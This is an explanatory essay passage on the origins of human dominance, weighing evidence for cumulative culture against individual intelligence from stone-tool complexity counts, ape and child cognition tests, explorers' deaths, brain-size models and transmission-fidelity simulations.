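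Whether the pigeons' route improvements count as cumulative culture depends on the definition. Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton, whose work Paige summarises, propose a core definition requiring only that animals improve a behaviour, pass on the improvement and repeat the process, which the pigeons do. Their extended definition adds features found in human culture, such as skills whose steps depend on one another, lineages that branch apart, and the combination of ideas from different lineages. The pigeons do not meet this extended definition, and a single pigeon could in principle have found the best route by itself.

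Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare human culture with animal culture and with other kinds of inheritance outside the genes. They argue that accumulation and accurate transmission, which are usually said to set human culture apart, cannot do so because both occur in other species. They propose instead that human culture is special because it is open-ended, with no evident limit to the variety of things it can come to include.

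Pigeons' flight paths can improve only until they are nearly direct, whereas a stone blade can become part of a spear, which makes new kinds of hunting possible, and these create uses for other tools. Morgan and Feldman tentatively trace this open-ended improvement to the human ability to plan long sequences of actions with smaller goals nested inside larger ones.

The proposal fits the animal evidence better than the claim that only humans accumulate culture, but it makes the difference harder to measure. An observer can count improvements, but a tradition that has stopped improving may have reached a limit or may only have paused. The archaeological record covers long enough periods to help distinguish the two.

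### The same stone tools for 300,000 years

The Oldowan is the oldest known tradition of systematically making sharp-edged stone tools. Toolmakers struck one stone, the core, with another to break off a thin flake with a cutting edge. The earliest examples come from East Africa and are 2.6 to 2.9 million years old.

*Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes three excavated layers of these tools at Namorotukunan, in northern Kenya, about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. The layers contained 198, 775 and 317 artefacts, mostly sharp flakes and fragments. The toolmakers used much the same technique in all three. They favoured chalcedony, a fine-grained stone that breaks predictably, which made up a far larger share of the artefacts than of the nearby gravel. Cut marks on bones from the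 middle layer show that they butchered large mammals.

The Namorotukunan toolmakers were skilled enough to know where and at what angle to strike a stone. Their flakes as a whole therefore differ from those that capuchins and macaques sometimes break off by accident when they pound stones, though a single flake can look similar. Later Oldowan toolmakers turned the core to use another side, but the Namorotukunan toolmakers rarely did, and they did not start doing it regularly in 300,000 years, which is as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

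Estimated local rainfall fell from as much as 855 millimetres a year in the older sediments to less than 300 after 2.75 million years ago, and wildfires became more common. Similarly, *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* reports uniform Oldowan tools at a site in Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania, throughout a 235,000-year period, in settings that ranged from fern meadows to very dry steppe. The same few tools evidently worked in many places, which may be one reason nobody changed them.

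In George Washington University's *Stone Tools Through Generations* (2025), Braun calls the finds "a long-standing technological tradition". They are weaker evidence that each generation taught the next than this phrase may suggest, because the layers are about 150,000 years apart and hominins could have lost and reinvented the technique many times in between. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022), Snyder, Reeves and Tennie argue that untaught individuals can work out such techniques alone, but their evidence comes from modern people, whose brains are much larger than those of early toolmakers. In an earlier experiment by Morgan and colleagues, modern people made flakes more efficiently when taught. Teaching may therefore have helped early hominins without being necessary, but the tools did not improve either way.

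### Counting the steps in a stone tool

To find out when toolmaking went beyond what an individual could discover, archaeologists need a way to compare very different tools. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (Perreault, Brantingham and colleagues, 2013) proposed counting "procedural units", the distinct kinds of step that go into making a tool. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists 33 of them, from striking with a hard hammer to heating the stone so that it flakes more easily. Paige and Perreault read published descriptions of each technology and marked each step as present or absent, so a step counts once however often the toolmaker repeats it.

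The baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture came from two sources. The first was the tools of other primates. Nut cracking with a hammer and an anvil has two steps, and the Goualougo termite probe has six. The second was an experiment in which Mark Moore and Yinika Perston struck flakes from stones at randomly chosen points, with no plan for the result. This still produced objects that resembled handaxes and carefully prepared cores. The longest sequence in the experiment had five steps.

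The cores from Nyabusosi, a site in Uganda about 1.8 million years old, show how the count works.

| Step | Random flaking | Nyabusosi |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the core with a hard hammer | Yes | Yes |
| Hold the core in the hand | Yes | Yes |
| Turn the core between blows | Yes | Yes |
| Shape one face with flakes struck inward from the edge | Yes | Yes |
| Remove a flake that runs past the middle of the core | Yes | Yes |
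| Prepare the striking surface by removing small flakes across it | No | Yes |
| Strike flakes along the sides to keep the face curved | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** |

The Nyabusosi cores take two more steps than random flaking and one more than the termite probe. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) applied the method to the whole record, using 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites (ScienceAlert, *A critical boom in technology traced back*). Before 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four steps. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they had four to seven (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024), only slightly more than the baselines. After that, they had five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture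 by at least 600,000 years ago.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because hominins began fixing stone points to wooden shafts in that period. Making such a tool requires making several parts separately and then joining them, which is very hard to learn just by watching.

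### Objections to the step count

The estimated date when hominins came to rely on cumulative culture depends on how far a tool must exceed the baseline. In his 2022 thesis, which used nearly the same method on 56 sequences, Paige treated the seven steps at Nyabusosi as a sign of such reliance by about two million years ago. The 2024 paper required a statistically significant rise above the baseline and put the date more than a million years later, a far bigger change than any new discovery has made. The 2024 standard is better because one extra step could easily reflect how someone described a stone.

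The early sample is also small. Only 12 of the 56 sequences in the thesis were older than about 770,000 years, while 28 fell between then and the end of the last ice age. A larger sample usually has a higher maximum, so the longest sequences would probably have become longer even if nothing had changed. Sample size cannot explain the whole rise, because the median also doubled, from five steps to ten.

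Gaps in the data may hide early innovations. The 2023 dataset had nothing from Asia, South America or West Africa. *Technological innovations at the onset of the Mid-Pleistocene Climate Transition* reports better toolmaking skills and new techniques in northern China about 1.1 million years ago. Archaeologists also tend to write about the most advanced tools at a site. Research groups use different terms, and *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* warns that some of the apparent variation between sites in what counts as a "prepared core" may come from terminology alone.

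Counting steps may also measure the wrong thing, because ten simple actions in a row can be easier to learn than five that depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* therefore counts levels of nested actions, and finds four in making an Oldowan flake and six in making a late handaxe. Dietrich Stout and colleagues instead count the hidden states they infer from a toolmaker's sequence of actions (Emory University, 2021). *Complexity and technological evolution* had earlier argued that no existing dataset adequately tested the belief that technology grows more complex over time.

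A given termite probe may not go through all six steps in the baseline, because they include a repair and Paige combined them from observations of a whole group. A simple tool could also have been copied, since people copy many things they could invent for themselves. The count can therefore show that cumulative culture existed by a certain time, but not that it was absent before. Stone is also nearly all that survives from the earliest periods. Hominins may have been improving wooden tools, bags or ways of tracking animals while their stone tools stayed the same.

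These objections make the date of 600,000 years ago uncertain, but they cast much less doubt on the long standstill before it, which can be seen at individual sites such as Namorotukunan without counting steps.

### Why tool-making alone did not bring power

The stone-tool record begins 3.3 million years ago. If the rise in tool complexity came 600,000 years ago, then for more than four-fifths of that record hominins made their tools with no more than seven kinds of step. They were skilled enough to select the right stone, butcher large animals and live in changing environments. If tool-making ability alone brought power over other species, that power should have appeared early and been obvious.

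Tool use may have given hominins dominance over other species early on. Emerging evidence suggests that they contributed to losses of large animals in Africa and Eurasia before *Homo sapiens* spread, though those losses were mild compared with later ones in Australia and the Americas. Chimpanzees are a clearer case of tool use without dominance, because they have several kinds of tool and leopards still kill them.

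A tool that stays the same for thousands of generations gives its owner an advantage, much as a claw does, but prey and rivals have time to evolve defences against it. This may partly explain why large animals survived best in Africa, where they had lived with toolmaking hominins the longest. When a toolkit improves within a few generations, slow-breeding animals don't have time to adapt. By this reasoning, dominance depends more on how fast tools improve than on the ability to make them.

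Even improving their tools does not seem to have been enough to make hominins dominant. About 540,000 years separate the proposed rise in tool complexity from the start of the Australian extinctions. Paige also found no qualitative difference in complexity between the stone tools of Neanderthals and those of *Homo sapiens* living before the end of the last ice age. Neanderthals therefore had both large brains and tools well above the baseline. If *Homo sapiens* caused the later losses of large animals in Eurasia, its advantage must have come from something other than the number of steps in its stone tools, such as group size, cooperation, or weapons made of materials that have since rotted away.

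## Whether individual humans out-think other apes

Individual intelligence might still explain human dominance, because somebody has to think of each improvement to a group's tools. Researchers have tested this by giving apes and people the same puzzles. They have also looked at what happens to capable adults stranded in places where they don't know how to live.

### The cognitive niche

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". A niche is an organism's role in its ecosystem, and they thought the human role was to get past other species' defences by reasoning about cause and effect. The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010).

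Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that needs it. Prey animals therefore evolve speed, armour and camouflage, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, such as livers that break the poisons down. Each side takes many generations to respond to the other, but a person who understands how a defence works may find a way round it within days, by building a trap or cooking a poisonous root. Pinker links this advantage to the loss of large animals in places that people had just entered.

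Pinker illustrates such reasoning with an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects that gather at its mouth. They burn material from old termite nests there, because it gives off thick smoke, and seal any other exits the smoke reveals. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and missed. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot knocking underground. They dug where they heard it and reached the armadillo at once.

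Burrows protect armadillos from most predators, and armadillos cannot evolve a new defence in the course of a hunt. But Pinker acknowledges that the hunters inherited some of their reasoning and improvised the rest, and that the hunt took several people who could talk to one another. In the full hypothesis, reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, and each made the others more useful. The combination's success therefore cannot show that individual reasoning was decisive. The extinctions cannot show this either, because a new weapon is just as deadly to a mammoth whether the hunter invented it or learned it from a grandparent.

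### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared individuals directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of food under moving cups or telling from a rattle which container held a reward. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying to do, or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

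The children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task if humans are just more intelligent in general, but only on the social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from one another. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
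| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' attention and goals | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which let children learn what their group knows. On this view, most of the other mental advantages of human adults come from that early learning.

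The equal scores on causality are misleading, though. One of the four causality tasks was a single trial in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. In the other three tasks the subject had to infer something before acting, and the children did better on every one. Without the stick task, the children lead on causality by about 80% to 63%. Those three tasks are also closer to the reasoning Tooby and DeVore had in mind. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example.

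Lucky guesses also make the physical scores look more alike than they should. Subjects could succeed by chance on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. In a task with two cups, a subject that knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses will score 75%, while one that knows it a quarter of the time will score 62.5%. The first subject knows the answer twice as often but scores only 12.5 points higher.

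Later results also suggest that the tests are too coarse to rank species by intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. If these tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that the two reason equally well.

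The children were also only two and a half, an age after which the human brain keeps growing for years, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children because older ones have had more schooling, so the experiment cannot show what a mature human brain could do without much culture. Testing older children would not solve the problem, because they have absorbed more culture as well as grown larger brains.

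Critics might also object that the apes were captive and that humans ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the apes lived in rich, semi-natural surroundings and had grown up around people. The children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects. Earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference between apes dealing with a human and apes dealing with another ape.

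The reply is reasonable, but Herrmann and colleagues also mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Dogs have no cumulative culture, so their success suggests that the social tasks partly measure how well an animal responds to people. Only three trials tested learning from a demonstration, but without them the children's social lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Chimpanzees may also need more demonstrations than children, and those that learned to work the peanut box in Zambia had watched many. These doubts affect the size of the children's social advantage, but even 20 points is a large gap.

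### A chimpanzee with a good memory for numbers

In one famous memory test, a chimpanzee did better than human adults. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught chimpanzees at Kyoto University to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed five numerals in scattered positions, sometimes for only 210 milliseconds, before covering them with white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Random touching would succeed once in 120 attempts, and 210 milliseconds is too short to look around the screen.

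A young male chimpanzee named Ayumu was about equally accurate whether he saw the numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. Nine university students became less accurate as the time got shorter, and Ayumu clearly beat them at the two shorter times. But his mother, Ai, who had worked with numerals for much longer, did worse than the average student.

Ayumu had also practised far more than the students. After long training on numerals, he completed ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79% at the shortest display time. Two people are a tiny sample, but enough to show that human memory can reach that accuracy. This contest therefore gives little support to Stuart Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably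 have better short-term memory, even for digits.

A newer experiment has the same weakness, because its human adults had no training. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), Ayumu and another chimpanzee responded in about 700 milliseconds, while the adults took about 1,000 for single-digit numerals and 1,500 for two-digit ones.

Other research suggests that adult humans can keep more in mind while they act. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, like a child of four or five, while adult humans can hold about seven. The chimpanzee figure is rough because Read first inferred it from how the animals crack nuts, and some psychologists put the human figure nearer four. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* (2019) reports that chimpanzees did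 about as well as seven-year-olds in an experiment that needed little training. On either estimate, adult humans have an advantage, which would help with a plan that has as many steps as the armadillo hunt.

### Burke, Wills and the nardoo plant

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts much less weight on individual intelligence. He supports the rival "cultural niche" hypothesis, that humans succeed mainly by learning from others what no individual could work out alone. He told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that the human ability to adapt to new environments is due to learning from others, "not to our raw brainpower". Part of the evidence comes from European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people were living well.

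Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills led an expedition across Australia in 1860 and 1861. According to The Dig Tree, a website about the expedition, they got back to their depot with a companion, John King, on 21 April 1861. They were starving, and their support party had left only a few basic rations. The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people of the area, offered them food, but State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* reports that Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused their gifts.

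When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men lived mainly on nardoo, a fern that looks like clover. Its hard spore cases contain starch, but also thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to the Australian Native Plants Society, Aboriginal people ground the cases to flour and mixed it with plenty of water, which washed out or diluted the enzyme. The explorers had seen the local people making nardoo cakes and copied them, but did not soak the flour.

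Burke, Wills and King ate nardoo and grew weaker. Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant" apart from the weakness, because the nardoo satisfied his appetite. He and Burke died, probably of beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1. King went to find the Yandruwandha and survived. In later testimony quoted by the National Museum of Australia, he said that they took pity on him and gave him "plenty to eat".

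The explorers may have needed to know more than how to soak nardoo. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* points out that the usual preparation removes only part of the enzyme's effect, and that the Yandruwandha got vitamins from a varied diet. The Dig Tree also stresses the need to eat nardoo with protein. If the rest of the diet mattered too, soaking alone might not have saved the explorers.

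This counts against one part of the cognitive niche hypothesis. Pinker lists removing plant poisons among the achievements of causal reasoning, but it is hard to see how Wills could have reasoned his way to safe nardoo. The plant filled his stomach and harmed him over weeks, and he could easily have blamed his weakness on hunger and exhaustion. The Yandruwandha knew no more about vitamins than anyone else in 1861, but they had a way of preparing nardoo that made it safe to eat.

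King's survival is harder to interpret. He was no more intelligent after he joined the Yandruwandha than before, so individual intelligence cannot explain why he lived. But they fed him, so he may have owed his life to their generosity more than to anything he learned from them.

### Office workers against monkeys

Henrich makes the same point with an imaginary contest in Inquirer's *Our collective brain* (2016). You and your work colleagues parachute into a remote African forest, and so does a troop of capuchin monkeys. Neither side has knives, matches, clothes or medicine, and the side with more survivors after a year wins. Henrich expects the monkeys to win easily, because most office workers cannot make a bow, light a fire without matches or tell which plants are poisonous.

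Capuchins come from Central and South America, so the African forest would be new to them too. That makes the contest fairer, since they would know as little about the local plants as the humans. But the monkeys would still have fur, strong climbing skills and bodies suited to raw food. If they won, these physical advantages might explain the result as much as any limits of the humans' minds.

Nobody has run the contest, and even a real one would not compare human and monkey intelligence alone, because culture has shaped what office workers can do. They spent years learning to read contracts and use spreadsheets while other people grew their food, so they may be worse at foraging than their brains would allow. But they would also take useful knowledge into the forest, for example that fire is possible and that dirty water can cause disease. Burke and Wills, too, had learned a great deal,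 but little of it suited Cooper Creek, where they died.

The time limit also matters, because Tooby and DeVore propose that people can overcome other species' defences within a *lifetime*. Wills was already starving when he reached the empty depot, and he was still writing in his journal about nine weeks later, on 26 June. His death shows that a clever adult cannot always work out how to eat in nine weeks, but it does not show that a healthy group with several years would fail. Such stories are also a biased sample, because writers who want to show the importance of local knowledge choose expeditions that failed.

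A fairer test would need people who had grown up without any culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child raised this way would develop few distinctively human abilities, but nobody could ethically run the experiment. The explorers' deaths support only the limited conclusion that even well-educated adults may not find enough food in an unfamiliar place, and that in such a situation the human brain alone gives them no power over other species.

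### What made human brains grow

Another way to judge the importance of individual reasoning is to ask why humans evolved such large brains. A brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour a bigger one only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it needs. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a mathematical model to find out what kind of problem could have made a bigger brain worth that energy.

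In the model, a female divides her energy at each age between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to get more energy. She may face nature alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or team up with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of these challenges, worked out which pattern of growth would evolve, and compared the resulting adult's brain and body weights with a real woman's, which are about 1.3 and 50 kilograms.

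The best match came when 60% of the challenges were ecological (one individual against nature), 30% were cooperative and 10% were competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed nothing. With this mix the model produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms.

These percentages describe how often individuals face each kind of challenge, so they do not mean that cooperation caused 30% of human brain growth. In the model, ecological challenges enlarged the brain. Cooperation made it smaller, because an individual who could rely on a partner's skills needed fewer of her own. Competition between individuals produced either smaller brains or large brains on bodies that were too small. When such competition became common, growth could stop altogether, because competing against large-brained rivals made energy too hard to get.

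This seems to favour the cognitive niche, but "ecological" describes how an individual uses a skill, not where she got it. A woman who digs up roots alone is meeting an ecological challenge, even if her mother taught her the method.

Brains also reached human size in the model only when the benefits of further learning stayed high as skill increased, rather than levelling off quickly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept these benefits high, because a young person can learn more from a whole population than from her own experience. The anthropologist Richard McElreath praises the method in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018) but points out that the model doesn't include cultural change, so the suggestion remains speculative. Some of the model's predictions also depend on details such as how skill improves reproductive success.

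A later version, González-Forero's *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. Selection instead favours fertility, which depends on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. Brain size increases with the number of follicles because of how the body develops, but only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and, apparently, cumulative culture. A difficult environment matters in both versions, but the one from six years earlier treated ecological problems as the main driver of brain growth, while this one treats large brains as a by-product of selection for fertility.

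*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that the model gives individuals the same chance of survival at every age, which limits what any version of it can reveal about dominance. Skills in the model bring in energy but cannot help anyone escape or kill a leopard. If large brains helped our ancestors partly by protecting them from predators, the model would not capture that benefit.

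Comparisons between living primates give the ecological explanation some independent support. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) finds that daily travel distance (a rough measure of how hard it is to find food) predicts overall brain size better than population density (a rough measure of social complexity). The two measures had similar effects for the frontal pole, a region involved in planning.

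### Inventing and learning from others

Individual humans may have a real advantage over other apes. Young children are already better than chimpanzees at inferring hidden causes, and adults can probably keep more steps in mind. The tests do not show how large the advantage is in adults, because every adult anyone could test has spent years learning from other people.

Learning to hunt takes a very long time, even in societies without schools. Pinker cites research by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. Growing stronger may explain part of the delay, but Pinker takes the late peak as evidence that hunting depends on knowledge. If hunters could easily work out for themselves how to defeat an animal's defences, they should not need such a long apprenticeship.

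Henrich also gives individual intelligence a role. He writes that cultural progress makes use of the "serendipitous insights and mistakes" that intelligence produces. For example, somebody had to notice that a certain kind of termite nest burns well. He and Pinker disagree mostly about how far one person can get before needing other people's insights.

The same mental abilities may serve both invention and learning from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models brains as having evolved to store and manage useful information, whether an animal discovers it alone or gets it from others. If that is right, selection for either invention or learning from others could improve the other.

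Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from companions. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to both species in zoos, where their living conditions were similar. The Sumatrans solved them better, and were also more cautious and better at holding back an impulse. Herrmann and colleagues likewise found that self-restraint went with better scores on physical tasks in children, chimpanzees and orangutans, and that the children showed the most self-restraint. So a social life may favour self-restraint, which then helps an individual solve problems alone. However, this is only one comparison between two orangutan species, and Sumatra and Borneo differ in other ways that could have affected how their orangutans evolved.

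The puzzle-box experiments on chimpanzees and bees separated invention from learning for a single task, but nobody can separate them over a human life. The man who found the armadillo with a vine had a new idea, but he had presumably learned from other people how to tie a knot and hunt armadillos. Learning can also depend on reasoning. The explorers copied the nardoo cakes but left out the water, perhaps because they saw no reason for it. If they had understood what the water did, they would have been much less likely to leave it out.

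## How cultural learning accumulates technology

People can improve a tool over many generations even if none of them understands why it works. This claim is central to the cultural niche hypothesis. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) defend that hypothesis against the view that humans succeed mainly by reasoning. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at working out causes. But they doubt that this advantage alone could have let tropical foragers spread to almost every habitat on land, including the Arctic.

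Inuit hunters in the central Canadian Arctic had to know a great deal to kill a seal in winter. They waited at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He covered most of the hole with snow, laid a bit of down across the gap, and stood still in the dark until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head tied to a braided sinew line, so he could hold the seal until it tired. He also needed warm boots, a snow house and a lamp that burned seal fat.

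Burke and Wills may have run out of time to learn, but Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition had about two years. Its ships froze in near King William Island in 1846, in the territory of the Netsilik Inuit, and every man died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen only a handful, and lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men. Still, their failure over two years casts doubt on the idea that capable people can quickly work out how to survive in an unfamiliar place.

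### How copying improves a bow

Suppose you notice that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. His is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew on its back. You copy all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. Your bow improves anyway, and so do the bows of other people who copy good archers, because better bows tend to have the better plait. Somebody else may copy the shape of the best bow in the village and the plait used by the best hunter in the next village. The result could be better than any bow of the previous generation, even though nobody has invented anything.

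This example from Boyd and colleagues shows most of their mechanism. Tools vary, learners copy the more successful ones, and some learners combine features from several makers. The rest of the mechanism is that copying preserves earlier improvements. An animal that cannot copy starts from scratch and whatever it works out dies with it, whereas a young bow maker starts from a bow that already works. Unless that bow is already as good as it can be, about half of all very small random changes will improve it, while most large ones will ruin it.

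The kayak keel of West Greenland had a similar history. When Inuit hunters first got guns, they could not use them from a kayak because it veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to his stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep a kayak steady enough for shooting, and hunters improved them over the next 50 years.

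Luck and copying were important here, but so was thought. Reimer knew what problem he wanted to solve, had already tried trailing a line behind the boat, and saw that part of a large ship might help a small one.

### Why copying has to be selective

Boyd and colleagues show that being able to copy does not necessarily make a species better off, even though copying usually takes less effort than discovery. Suppose that behaviour suited to current conditions is worth 10 units to an animal, and that working it out alone takes effort equivalent to 4 units. An animal that learns alone gains 6. A copier avoids that effort, so copying spreads at first. But as copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and more end up with behaviour that suited earlier conditions. Copying keeps spreading until only 60% of copies are still useful. Copiers then gain 6 on average too, and the population is no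 better off than before anyone copied.

Copying helps the whole population only if it leads to better behaviour. It can do this when individuals learn for themselves where that is easy and copy where it is hard, when they add small improvements to what they copy, or when they choose successful people to copy from. This requirement is a problem for the simplest form of the cognitive niche hypothesis, in which clever individuals make discoveries and everyone else copies them with little effort.

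Learning from successful people often means copying things that seem pointless. When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some unnecessary actions, children copy every action, while chimpanzees mostly skip the ones they can see are useless. The chimpanzees' approach is more efficient in the experiment, but elsewhere a learner often cannot tell which steps matter. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives the example of traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise cannot get from maize, and so prevents pellagra, a terrible disease. When researchers asked people why they added the ash, they said it was just their custom. A cook who left it out because it seemed useless would have made the same kind of mistake as the explorers who did not soak their nardoo.

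Learners who trust custom over their own judgement will keep harmful practices as well as good ones if the harm is not obvious.

### How long a skill lasts

People can improve a skill only while somebody still has it. If a craft passes from one master to one apprentice in each generation, and each apprentice learns it correctly with probability *p* (the transmission fidelity), then the craft lasts 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, counting the inventor's. With a fidelity of 0.90 it lasts 10 generations, with 0.95 it lasts 20, and with 0.99 it lasts 100. When fidelity is already high, a small increase gives later generations far more time to find improvements.

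Real skills seldom depend on a single line of apprentices. In the peanut-box experiment in Zambia, 14 of the 64 chimpanzees that could watch a trained female learned the skill (about 22%). At that rate, a skill passed down a single line would last only 1.3 generations on average, but with 64 potential learners it would almost never disappear in one generation. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, modelled whole populations and found that the lifetime of a skill grows exponentially with fidelity, and grows faster in larger populations.

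In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) used simulations to test whether longer-lasting skills lead to more complex ones. The simulated group starts with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each step, it invents another simple skill, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland ran each simulation for 5,000 steps and varied how often each kind of event happened.

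In the simulations, complex culture developed only when losses made up half of the events or fewer, and it increased sharply as their share fell from 50% to 40%. The rate of loss on its own explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative the cultures became. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification about 10%. The rate at which groups invented simple skills from scratch had no significant effect.

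The threshold at one half is not very surprising, since a group that loses skills in more than half of all events is losing them faster than it gains them. Lewis and Laland therefore ran further simulations that varied each rate independently, and loss still mattered most. Their result about invention is weaker because the model allows only ten simple inventions and nobody in it can invent anything complex, so it could not have shown a brilliant inventor making a difference.

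Apes seem to copy much less accurately than humans. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, describe a study in which two-year-old children and 36 apes of four species watched a member of their own species operate devices that could be worked in two ways. The children tended to use the method they had seen from the first trial. The apes showed signs of copying only when the researchers pooled all their trials, and only on one of the two sets of tasks. Long-term studies of wild chimpanzees found that mothers let their young watch and take food, but did not point, correct them or guide their hands.

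Few other animals have evolved accurate copying, despite its usefulness, and a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues suggests why. When most individuals already learned from others, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved across a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When most individuals started out learning alone, copying had to be close to 100% accurate. The exact numbers depend on assumptions chosen to make social learning hard to evolve, but they illustrate the general problem that a brain specialised for learning from others is of little use until others know something worth learning.

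Nobody had measured the fidelity of social learning in different species when Lewis and Laland wrote, so these thresholds are hard to compare with real animals. Fidelity also doesn't have to mean exact imitation. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that learners who combine copying with trial and error may preserve a skill better, because exact copies can fail when conditions vary. For example, an apprentice whose wood differs from the master's needs to match how the master's bow shoots more than its exact dimensions.

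### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how the number of learners affects a skill that people can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as making straight arrows. In each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The average skill then changes by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *a* is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, *b* is how much the copies differ from one another, and *N* is the number of people learning from the same pool of experts. The natural logarithm of *N*, written ln *N*, grows more and more slowly as *N* increases. The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich uses to describe the results of copying.

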